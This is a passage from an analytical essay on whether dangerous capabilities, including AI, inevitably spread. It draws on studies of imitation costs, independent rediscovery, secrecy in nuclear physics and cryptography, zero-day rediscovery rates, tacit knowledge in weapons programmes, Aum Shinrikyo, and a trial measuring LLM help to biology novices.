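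The cost ratio varied widely between products, and for about half of them it was either below 0.40 or above 0.90. For about one in seven, imitating cost at least as much as inventing, usually because the innovator had know-how from long experience with related products. Patents do not contain such know-how, and rivals cannot easily get it elsewhere. Patents were a weak barrier to imitation. The firms estimated that patents raised its cost by a median of 11 per cent, though by about 30 per cent for prescription drugs. In *R&D and Innovation* (1984), Mansfield reports that competitors had imitated about 60 per cent of the patented innovations within four years of their introduction.

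These results support premise 2 more than premise 3. Information got out quickly, and legal protection did little to stop others from using it, but imitating an expensive innovation was still expensive. If a model costs $100 million to develop and the average ratio holds, the first imitator needs $65 million, which rules out every hobbyist and most universities. Mansfield's imitators were also established companies with laboratories, engineers and experience in the same industry. Outsiders would have needed more time and money, and many could not have done it at all. An innovation also counted as imitated as soon as one competitor had copied it, which raises the number of makers only from one to two, far short of the many holders in premise 4.

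### Where AI stands

Individuals have taken up chatbots very quickly. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users of ChatGPT in November 2023, a year after its launch, and 800 million in October 2025, roughly a tenth of the world's population. Relative to the size of its market, this growth was not unusual if that market is all of humanity, since an ordinary consumer product in the worked example above reaches a tenth of its eventual users in a little over two years. But ChatGPT could reach an unusually large market at once, because anyone with a phone and an internet connection can try it for free, while a refrigerator has to be manufactured, shipped and sold in a shop, and costs several weeks' wages.

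Companies have moved more slowly. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI in any of their business functions. In the readings available in August 2026, the share that did had risen from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, or about six percentage points a year. New adoptions in the Bass example peak at 11 points a year. An older version of the question covered only the production of goods and services and gave much lower figures, so the jump between the two series isn't evidence of growth. The survey also doesn't measure how much each firm uses AI.

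Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, explain the slow pace in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish three steps: inventing AI methods, building products with them, and making the changes needed before those products become very useful. They argue that the last step can go only as fast as organisations change. A hospital has to test a system, train its staff, decide who is liable for errors and rearrange its routines. The two compare this to the adoption of the electric motor. Factory owners gained little by replacing the steam engine with an electric motor, and the large gains came only decades later, when they redesigned factories around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor also discount the figures on how many people use AI. Surveys in 2024 found that about 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but that use amounted to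 only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

Mansfield found that in coal mining, steel, railways and brewing, it generally took more than ten years for all the major American firms to begin using important new techniques. In other surveys, he found that technical information leaked in about a year. The samples differ, but ignorance seems unlikely to have caused most of the delay. Companies had to pay for new equipment, and they waited until it was worth the money.

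This applies less well to misuse, because a misuser can skip nearly all of these steps. A swindler who wants AI to write fraudulent letters has no regulator to satisfy, no staff to retrain and no liability department. He can also tolerate frequent failure, since a fraud that fails 99 times in a hundred may still make money, whereas a hospital cannot use a system that is wrong one time in ten. Slow adoption by organisations therefore doesn't limit how quickly one person can start doing harm. It may even increase the harm, because banks and hospitals have to adopt new defences through the same slow procedures.

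The reply works best for harms that one person can commit at a keyboard. Someone who wants to cause mass casualties may need a laboratory, helpers and money, which bring organisational problems. The reply also does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim, which is about how soon AI transforms the economy. Neither side says much about the strong version of the argument, in which the number of companies that have bought the product makes no difference.

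The historical figures and the AI figures can be paired as follows.

| Historical measure | What spread | AI figure of the same kind | Common mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bass: first purchases of consumer durables | Use by households | People who have ever tried a chatbot | Weekly users, who come and go |
| Griliches: share of corn land under hybrid seed | Use by farms, weighted by land | Share of work done with AI | Share of firms that use AI at all |
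| Comin and Hobijn: years until a country adopts | First use in a country | Date when each country began using AI | Speed of growth in the United States alone |
| Mansfield: time and cost of a rival product | Ability to make | Time and cost for another developer to match a model | Any count of users |

Only the last row bears directly on who could build a dangerous system. Meta's two-year lag behind GPT-3 belongs in that row, and it is well within the four years in which rivals had copied most of the patented products Mansfield studied. One pair of models cannot show whether copying is faster in AI than in those products' industries. Like the imitators Mansfield had in mind, Meta was a large company that already employed the necessary experts and owned the machines.

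## Independent rediscovery and the limits of secrecy

When Meta's researchers set out to match GPT-3, they could read OpenAI's long paper on how it had trained the model. Premise 2 also covers a harder case, in which the discoverers say nothing and others have to find the idea themselves. How long the idea stays secret depends on how often different people independently make the same discovery and on how many people have to keep quiet.

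### Discoveries made more than once

Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz developed calculus independently, and that inventors in three countries have a claim to the light bulb. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions that several people had made at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention does not depend on any single inventor and becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, though nobody can know in advance what it will be.

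The sociologist Robert Merton, in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), named two preconditions for several people making the same discovery independently. The necessary knowledge and tools must have accumulated, and a fair number of investigators must be paying attention to the problem. In 1961 he had made the stronger claim that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). On this view, a discovery that only one person makes is the exception that needs explaining.

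One of Merton's examples is close to a test of secrecy. Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English scientist, left many of his findings in his notebooks, and others later made the same discoveries without seeing the notebooks. Even when rediscovery is inevitable, it can take decades. Cavendish found the relation between voltage and current now known as Ohm's law in 1781, and Georg Ohm published it 46 years later, in 1827.

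Many duplicates on such lists are only loosely the same. The writer Brian Potter, in a passage quoted by (Roughly) Daily, counts the integrated circuit as a double invention because Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented one in 1959. Kilby connected the parts of his circuit by hand with fine wires, whereas Noyce printed the connections onto the silicon, and only Noyce's version suited mass production. Whether they invented the same thing depends on how much detail the description includes. But some duplicates are exact. Seki Takakazu in Japan and Jakob Bernoulli in Switzerland both found the peculiar sequence of fractions now called the Bernoulli numbers, at a time when hardly any European science reached Japan.

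For a dangerous technology, loose similarity may be enough, since a second bomb that works differently can still destroy a city. A more serious weakness is that the lists include only multiple discoveries. A collection of 148 doesn't show how many discoveries were made only once, or how many nobody has made even though the preconditions have been in place for years.

### A simple model of rediscovery

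Suppose that n teams are working on a problem and that each has a chance h of finding the idea in a given year. All of them miss it with probability (1 − h)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ.

If 20 teams each have a 5 per cent chance per year, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64 per cent within one year and 87 per cent within two. A single team with the same annual chance would need more than 13 years to reach even odds. Merton's preconditions fit the formula because better knowledge and tools raise h, and attention raises n.

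The formula assumes that the teams' chances are independent, but they seldom are. Researchers read the same papers, use the same tools and apply for the same grants. Suppose there is an even chance that the popular approach can lead to the idea. If it can, each of the 20 teams has a 10 per cent chance of finding the idea each year, and if it can't, none of them can find it. Each team's chance is still 5 per cent on average, but the chance that somebody finds the idea within a year falls from 64 to 44 per cent. Over ten years, independent teams would almost certainly succeed, while teams that all used the popular approach would still have only an even chance unless that approach changed.

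Research fashions also cause discoveries to cluster in time, because when one team succeeds, others using the same approach are probably close behind. Even if many discoveries are nearly simultaneous, everyone could still be missing many other ideas.

Secrecy keeps both n and h lower, because an announcement draws new teams to a problem and tells them what to try. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, call the chance that a would-be attacker gets the knowledge anyway "counterfactual possession". The higher this chance, the less harm publication adds. But they warn that a researcher who publishes because another group soon will is treating other groups' behaviour as fixed, when those groups may be reasoning the same way. They think researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt.

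### Nuclear fission

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. If a neutron sets off a reaction that releases more than one new neutron, each of these can set off another, and the energy released grows enormously. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and offered it to the British Admiralty on condition that it stayed secret. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, a history published in Physics Today, writes that Szilard's British colleagues suspected him of wanting money and found the idea of scientific secrecy entirely alien.

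Szilard did not yet know which element would work. In January 1939, in New York, he learned that physicists had discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. If fission released enough neutrons, a bomb might be possible. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was well placed to measure the neutrons, and suggested that they hold back their results.

In mid-March Szilard and Edward Teller argued against publication. Enrico Fermi favoured it but gave way to the majority. Within a day or two they learned that the Paris team had published a paper reporting the extra neutrons. Szilard kept pressing for secrecy, and several American and British physicists were willing to join him. Joliot-Curie refused because he disliked secrecy, he doubted that everyone would comply, and an American news report had already revealed part of the story. In April his team published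 an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission, and within days German physicists wrote to their government about the possibility of a uranium weapon.

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* describes the dilemma Szilard faced. Few colleagues would stop publishing unless he explained the danger, but explaining it spread the dangerous idea further. Secrecy is also harder to maintain when many teams can make the same discovery independently. If 20 teams each have a 95 per cent chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all of them do is only about 36 per cent.

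Szilard's push for secrecy had more success from 1940, with the war under way. Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues discovered plutonium that December and sent their findings to the *Physical Review*, but the details did not appear until after the war, as Inference (2021) recounts. Fermi also withheld his measurement showing that pure graphite absorbs very few neutrons, which meant that this cheap material could be used in a reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite that was evidently impure and got a discouraging result, and the German project turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Historians dispute how much this set the Germans back, since some of them suspected that the graphite was impure. Still, withholding the graphite measurement worked better than Szilard's attempt to hide the chain reaction, because a rival could guess the general idea more easily than a number that took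 a careful experiment to measure.

A halt in publication can also reveal secret research. Early in 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, went to a university library to see how foreign colleagues had responded to a paper of his on fission. He found no responses, and noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. He inferred that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to say so. His letter probably wasn't decisive, because in autumn 1941 Soviet spies had already obtained a British report on the feasibility of a bomb.

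Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The first Soviet bomb, which exploded in August 1949, copied that design. Bostrom, relying on the historian David Holloway, writes that the Soviet effort would have succeeded within another year or two without spies. Perfect secrecy might therefore have extended the American monopoly from four years to five or six.

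Many of the scientists had expected this. According to CERN Courier, Szilard and James Franck were prominent among those who told policymakers that the ideas could not stay secret, and that many nations and even non-governmental groups could make bombs if they had fissionable material. They were right about the ideas, but access to the material turned out to matter more, which is why only nine states have the bomb today.

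### Public-key cryptography

Cryptography is a clearer case of rediscovery than nuclear physics, where spies make it hard to tell how long rediscovery alone would have taken. For most of history, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, which somebody had to carry from one to the other. In January 1970 James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, wrote an internal report arguing that they didn't need to share a key in advance. The receiver could publish one key for locking messages and keep a different key for unlocking them. Ellis showed that such a system could exist, but he had no practical way to build it.

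Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined GCHQ, found a way to do public-key encryption in 1973. The receiver multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product N along with another number, e. A sender turns the message into a number m and computes the remainder when mᵉ is divided by N. The receiver recovers m by raising that remainder to a secret power d, dividing by N and taking the remainder. With the primes 3 and 11, N is 33, and e = 3 and d = 7 work. The message 4 is encrypted as 31, the remainder when 4³ = 64 is divided by 33. The receiver then computes 31⁷ and divides it by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4. Anyone who can split N into its primes can work out d, but nobody knows a practical way to split N on ordinary computers when the primes are hundreds of digits long.

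The method takes a few lines to state, so it is an insight in the sense of premise 1. Cocks's colleague Malcolm Williamson found a related method for agreeing on a key in 1974. GCHQ judged both methods too slow for the computers of the time, made little use of them and kept them secret until 1997.

GCHQ kept its discoveries secret, but researchers outside it made the same ones. In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the same general idea as Ellis and the same key-agreement method as Williamson. In April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found Cocks's method, now known as RSA. The outside discoveries came after GCHQ's by nearly seven years for the general idea, about three and a half years for RSA, and under three years for the key-agreement method. No leak from GCHQ is known to have helped. The outside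 researchers had good reasons to look, since banks were beginning to move money by computer.

The US government then tried to restrict cryptography that others had discovered first. In 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, warned the main engineering society that presenting such research at a conference might break arms export laws. Hellman presented it anyway, and MIT posted copies of the RSA paper to thousands of people who requested it. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that gave ordinary users strong encryption, and it soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years but brought no charges. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed the program's code as a book, which anybody could legally take abroad and scan. A 1993 plan to put a government-approved chip into telephones, with the unlocking keys held for the police,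 failed within three years. In 2000 the United States lifted most of its restrictions on exporting encryption.

Officials had warned that strong encryption would protect terrorists and gangsters, and it does. It also enabled ransomware, a crime that hardly existed before. Gangs lock a victim's files with a public key, so the key that unlocks them is never on the victim's machine. But police found other ways to get criminals' data, such as seizing phones or breaking into their messaging services. Encryption also made online banking and shopping possible, and by 2016 WhatsApp was encrypting the messages of a billion people by default.

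This outcome is only weak evidence that AI will spread as harmlessly, because encryption mostly protects whoever uses it and cannot by itself injure anyone. The failure of restraint is more relevant. Anyone with an ordinary computer could run the code, so nothing prevented its use once the idea was no longer secret.

### Measured rates: software flaws

Researchers have counted rediscoveries of software flaws. A *zero-day* is a flaw for which the software's maker has not yet issued a fix. An intelligence agency that finds one can keep it secret and use it to break into computers, but so can anyone else who finds it, so the agency needs to know how likely rediscovery is.

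Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 zero-day exploits (programs that take advantage of undisclosed software flaws) in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report for the RAND Corporation. A private group had collected the exploits over 14 years and gave them access. They looked for signs that outsiders had since found and disclosed the same flaws. Outsiders did so for 0.87 per cent of the flaws in a typical 90 days, 5.76 per cent in a typical year, and about 40 per cent over the whole 14 years.

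Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found a higher rate in *Taking Stock*. They collected 2,679 records of serious flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android and the encryption library OpenSSL, and counted how often two separate parties had reported the same flaw. The overall rate was 12.7 per cent, with 10.8 per cent for Chrome and 21.9 per cent for Android. For both Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries came within a month. In an earlier version of the study, they reported higher rates for the two browsers because they had mistaken some automatically generated duplicates in Google's records for independent finds.

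The studies measured different things. Herr and colleagues counted flaws that people report to software makers, often for a reward. Many finders compete to examine the same popular programs, and some flaws are easy to spot. Figures from Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward schemes, support this. Finders duplicated 16.9 per cent of the most severe flaws but 28.1 per cent of those one grade below. The RAND stock came from a skilled team that wanted flaws it could use for a long time, so it had good reason to prefer obscure ones.

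Each method also misses some rediscoveries. Herr and colleagues could see a second report only if it came before the maker published a fix, since nobody bothers to report a flaw after that. The RAND count includes a rediscovery only if somebody made it public. Jason Healey of Columbia University objected in The Intercept (2017) that critics of secret stockpiles worry about other governments and criminals, who don't announce what they find. Boeck argues that nobody could calculate a true collision rate without seeing everyone else's zero-days. Both are right, so the RAND figure is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how often someone else has the same flaw.

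The two results may also be closer than they look. Ablon and Bogart estimate that an exploit survives for 6.9 years on average. If the yearly risk is constant, about 13 per cent of exploits are lost each year (1 − e^(−1/6.9)), more than twice their headline rate. The headline rate is a median over years that varied a great deal, and the survival estimate leaves out flaws in abandoned software, which nobody is likely to fix. Even so, half of the exploits in the survival analysis lasted at least five years. A single flaw among thousands can stay secret for quite a long time, but far more people search for the same major scientific idea.

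Not all of the rediscoveries were independent. Herr and colleagues give the example of two well-known researchers who kept finding flaws in Microsoft's malware scanner. Anyone who followed their announcements could tell that the scanner was a good place to look for more.

### Knowing that it can be done

Announcing a discovery helps others repeat it, even if the announcement doesn't explain how it was made. Suppose ten approaches to a problem look equally promising and a team can try one a year. If one of them works, the team will need five and a half years on average to find it. Learning that somebody else has succeeded removes the fear that all ten are dead ends, though it doesn't shorten one team's search. A sponsor who would not have risked the money before may now pay for ten teams to try them all at once. Learning which approach worked cuts the search to a year, even for a single team.

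Cryptography shows how much the number of searchers matters. GCHQ's mathematicians knew from Ellis's proof that a solution existed, but nearly four years passed before one of them found it. After Diffie and Hellman published the same problem, so that anyone could work on it, researchers solved it within about five months.

When the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945, it disclosed the most valuable fact about the atomic bomb, which was that it works. It then published an official account of the project that left out the details of the weapon. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Physics Today, 2012) describes how nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania, who opposed scientific secrecy, started from this account that autumn and extrapolated as far as their own knowledge allowed. By early 1946 they had a dense technical manuscript ready for publication, which displeased the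 War Department. Veterans of the bomb project were arguing at the time that there was "no secret to be kept", which was a fair description of the physics but an exaggeration overall, as the usefulness of Klaus Fuchs's spying to the Soviet Union had just shown.

### AI laboratories that publish less

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version, and OpenAI released the full model that November. Shevlane and Dafoe report that the students wanted to show how easily a malicious actor could do the same. They succeeded, but they worked from OpenAI's published description, so they copied the model rather than rediscovering it independently.

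Laboratories have since published less about how their systems work. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 in March 2023 left out the model's size, training data and training method. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying strategically valuable papers on generative AI by six months. In a yearly index of openness by Stanford University and partner institutions, the average score of major AI developers fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, although changes to the index's criteria may explain some of the fall.

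So far, this secrecy seems to have delayed rivals by months. OpenAI introduced o1, the first well-known reasoning model, in September 2024 and kept most of its method secret. But the company disclosed that the model had learned to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning, and that it improved with more training and more time to think. Rivals therefore knew that such a model was possible and roughly which methods to try. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a comparable model, with its weights and a paper on the method. Another Chinese company, Moonshot, described a similar approach on the same day. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, acknowledged that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

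Something similar happened in mathematics. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced within days of each other that their experimental models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and neither published its full method. That November DeepSeek released an open-weight model that reached the same standard, and again published a paper with it.

These cases probably make AI secrets look shorter-lived than they are. A method that no rival has found can't be among them, just as a zero-day that nobody else has reported never enters the statistics. DeepSeek's independence is also disputed. OpenAI accused it of distilling from OpenAI's models, which would have given it examples of good answers as well as a hint. In both cases, the rediscoverers were well-funded companies with experienced staff.

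Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to help most those who can apply an idea but couldn't have found it themselves, and the case of R1 supports this. Within days of DeepSeek's paper, a group at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect in a small model for about $30. Such groups could have tried after o1 came out, but they began serious work only once DeepSeek had explained the method. In January 2026 DeepSeek expanded the paper from 22 pages to more than 80, with much more detail on the training. A laboratory therefore can't keep a method secret once a capable rival decides to publish it, as Szilard found with Joliot-Curie.

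If Sourbut is right that theft, released models and distillation speed up followers more than papers do, publishing less will do little to slow the companies closest to the frontier. It may hold back universities and small firms for longer, at least until a rival publishes. Many of the people who study AI's dangers and build defences against them work there, so secrecy that delays misuse also delays their work.

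## What an insight needs besides being known

The Berkeley group that followed DeepSeek's paper worked only with a small model. To reproduce R1 itself, the group would have needed hundreds of costly chips and people who could keep them running together. Publishing an idea doesn't remove such requirements, and premise 3 is that many people will eventually meet them.

Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists some of what a nation needs to build nuclear weapons, including fissile material, processing plants, computing power, money and a test site. The list also includes physicists, chemists and other specialists, and institutions that can manage a large construction project. Much of these specialists' skill is *tacit knowledge*, which people learn by practice or from one another because written instructions don't convey it.

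### A bomb on paper

In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, set out to learn how far a small country could get toward a nuclear weapon using only published literature. It asked two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a credible one without any classified information. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that has published the declassified records, the physicists could write to the committee that oversaw them but not talk to it, because they might have learned from a raised eyebrow that they were on the right track.

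The laboratory called this the Nth Country Experiment. After about three person-years of work, Dobson and Selden had a final design, apparently detailed enough for a machine shop to work from. According to Dobson, the weapons designer James Frank told them that the bomb would have exploded with roughly the force of the one dropped on Hiroshima. Unlike the wartime physicists at Los Alamos, they knew that a bomb was possible and could read twenty years of published work on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors.

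The result suggests that by the mid-1960s keeping the design of a basic bomb secret no longer offered much protection. But Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have succeeded. The laboratory chose people who had already shown they could do independent research, and these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. The participants also recorded possible security leaks at the laboratory, so they may not have been completely isolated.

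Nobody built the device. In *Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012), the historian Alex Wellerstein objects to headlines that suggest otherwise. The laboratory estimated that the reactor and processing plants needed to turn the design into a weapon would have cost about $60 million at the prices of the time, plus $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. If 300 people ran the plants for three years, the design would account for about a third of one per cent of the combined labour.

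### Whether the bomb could be uninvented

When Frank briefed officials on the experiment, he conceded that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts about a bomb, but said that understanding is much harder to transfer. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) later developed this into a general argument in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They claim that if design work stopped and no new generation learned it from the old one, nuclear weapons would "in an important (though qualified) sense" be uninvented. Even with the surviving physics textbooks, anyone who wanted a bomb would have to relearn, by trial and error, much of what the first builders had learned.

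MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), which reprints the article, shows how much the first builders underestimated the practical work. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed Los Alamos, thought about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems. Within about three years the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them doing engineering that the physicists had expected to be simple.

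Copying the atomic bomb wasn't quick either. Even with Klaus Fuchs's description, the Soviet Union took slightly longer to build its copy than the Americans had taken to build the original. Britain still needed five years, even though more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos and had compiled a manual from memory. Both countries also had to produce their own fissile material during that time, so MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that nobody can tell how long the design alone would have taken.

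MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American weapons designers, who said that a newcomer needs five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One had tried and failed to put everything he knew into a classified textbook. In the late 1980s the United States had perhaps fifty to seventy good designers. Many of the designers were resisting a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to stress experience and judgement. But MacKenzie and Spinardi report that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge.

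The United States has since lost some of this knowledge by accident. In the 2000s it found that it could no longer make a material needed to refurbish one type of warhead. According to a 2009 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, the weapons agency had kept few records from the 1980s, and almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. The agency spent about $69 million relearning it, with a delay of at least a year. A rich organisation with strong reasons to preserve an important skill had therefore lost it within about twenty years, though recovering it took less time than that.

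The Edinburgh argument is more consistent with the Nth Country Experiment than it may seem. Dobson and Selden designed a basic bomb, whereas most of the interviewed designers had spent their careers on far more sophisticated ones. Mackenzie and Spinardi concede in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that people prepared to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly. The diffusion argument is about such people. A reckless builder doesn't need a reliable product, because one that runs but works badly can be dangerous.

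### Skill that comes in a box

Tacit knowledge becomes less of a barrier when someone builds it into a product. Sociologists call this black-boxing, because the buyer gets the result without having to understand what happens inside. At Los Alamos, groups of women spent weeks on the bomb's arithmetic with mechanical calculators. By the mid-1990s, as MacKenzie notes, anyone could buy a computer as fast as the ones American weapons laboratories had used in the early 1970s.

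Iraq's nuclear programme shows how far a country can get by buying equipment. The programme apparently began in the mid-1970s, with plenty of money and a thorough collection of published research. Iraq bought specialised equipment from companies in Germany, the United States, Britain and elsewhere. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found at least five bomb designs on paper but no final one, and Iraq had not made enough fissile material for a single bomb. MacKenzie attributes this largely to a shortage of people skilled enough to operate the equipment. Israel's bombing of a key reactor in 1981 also contributed, and experts still disagree about how close Iraq came to building a bomb. The purchases seem to have removed some obstacles, but Iraq still lacked experienced staff, whom its suppliers couldn't provide.

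Materials and equipment are a barrier only while they are scarce or closely watched. Fissile material is still both, but compute is sold openly and keeps getting cheaper.

### Organisation

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz asks why some armed forces adopt a new way of fighting and others don't, even when all of them know about it. Under his adoption-capacity theory, an adopter must be able to pay for the change and to reorganise itself. Paying is easier when civilian industry already makes the parts. Horowitz expects reorganising to be easier for a force that defines its purpose broadly, spends money on experiments, and is young enough that few established groups inside it can block reform.

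Rich states should be the first to adopt an innovation that is expensive but requires little reorganisation, while young organisations should have the advantage when it is cheap but disruptive. Aircraft carriers are both expensive and disruptive, and few navies have ever operated large fleets of them, although they have been widely known for a century. Suicide bombing costs almost nothing, and its methods are widely known. Yet older groups such as the Irish Republican Army (IRA) did not take it up the way many younger groups did. Horowitz attributes this to their settled routines, but the IRA may also have feared losing the support of its own community. With so few cases, it is hard to separate the two explanations.

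Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli make the stronger claim in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that advanced weapons have become harder to imitate, even for a state that spends heavily and steals the plans. They attribute this to complexity. By their account, a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. An aircraft with 300 parts has about 45,000 pairs of parts that might interfere, and one with 300,000 has about 45 billion. Most pairs never interact, but engineers have to discover which ones do, and a large organisation accumulates that knowledge over many projects. Germany launched its first modern battleship two years after Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906. China's stealth fighter first flew fourteen years after the American F-22, and for years afterwards it lacked a suitable Chinese engine.

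China has since put hundreds of these fighters into service, so complexity delayed this but didn't prevent it. The claim also concerns the most advanced weapons, while armies in Ukraine have done enormous damage with small drones that almost any workshop can assemble from commercial parts.

A spy who steals the plans of an F-22 fighter still needs factories, suppliers and test pilots, but stolen AI model weights are ready to run. Gilli and Gilli's argument therefore applies to groups that want to train their own frontier model, and hardly at all to those that download or steal one.

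### Aum Shinrikyo

States have had trouble developing biological weapons too. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ouagrham-Gormley, 2015), a study of past programmes, concludes that such weapons take a long time and a great deal of money to develop, and rarely meet expectations however much a state invests. The best-documented attempt by a non-state group had similar results.

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese cult with thousands of members, some of them trained scientists, and assets that most estimates put in the hundreds of millions of dollars. In the early 1990s it tried to make biological and chemical weapons. In March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. The cult had earlier tried several times to spread biological agents, but investigators know of no deaths from those attempts.

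The fullest account is *Aum Shinrikyo*, a study by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). It draws on extensive interviews with leading members of the cult, some of them on death row (NTI, *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*). Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, thinks the cult's biological programme depended more on practice than its chemical one. He said that a suitably trained chemist can follow a recipe, but "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The cult's lead biologist, Seiichi Endo, had trained on viruses, which did not give him that experience.

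In an earlier article, *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley puts more weight on management. She argues that the way a programme organises its work and people can advance it or hold it back, and that poor management held back Aum as it had held back states. Secrecy makes the problem worse. People pick up tacit knowledge by watching colleagues and asking them questions, but a covert programme has to keep its members apart and can't invite outside experts to point out mistakes. The diffusion argument is about people planning mass murder, who face this barrier because they have to hide.

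Bleek points out in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts* that failure didn't discourage the cult. But persistence alone may not help much, because a group that lacks an essential skill will keep failing until it learns the skill or recruits someone who has it.

Bleek counts only one other known non-state attempt to make and spread biological weapons of this kind, the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory had sent them. He died before any trial, and a later review by the National Academy of Sciences found that the scientific evidence alone did not settle the question. If the FBI was right, one experienced person with a professional laboratory achieved what a rich cult could not. Two cases are too few to estimate how often such attempts succeed, but they suggest that skill was harder to replace than money.

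### Whether AI supplies the missing skill

Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that a chatbot could serve as the experienced colleague Aum lacked. In a podcast summarised by George Mason University (2024), she argues that new technologies, including AI, bring their own problems, which take new expertise to solve.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the question in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet. The other could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biological questions switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together stood in for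 the laboratory work of making a virus. Their only training was in safety and, before the groups were divided, four hours on how to use AI models. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of those with AI succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of those without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

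Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. They had not planned this analysis, so it deserves less trust than the main measure. People with AI also got further on average before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

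The trial turned out to be too small. Hong and colleagues had assumed success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The main result is therefore evidence against a very large benefit but not against a moderate one.

Surprisingly, more than half of the trial's participants without AI managed to grow cells. This requires sterile technique and an eye for whether the cells are healthy, tacit skills that people normally learn from a mentor. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, so video may already be teaching some tacit skills that text could not. The models were least useful when participants had to choose the right materials from genetic sequences, because they often gave wrong answers that novices could not easily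 recognize. An expert might have noticed the errors, so a trained team could have gained more from the same models.

The study design removed the other barriers by giving participants a fully equipped laboratory and a stocked inventory, letting them work openly, and not requiring anyone to manage a team. Even if AI had helped participants a lot, the study would not have shown that novices could set up such a laboratory themselves.

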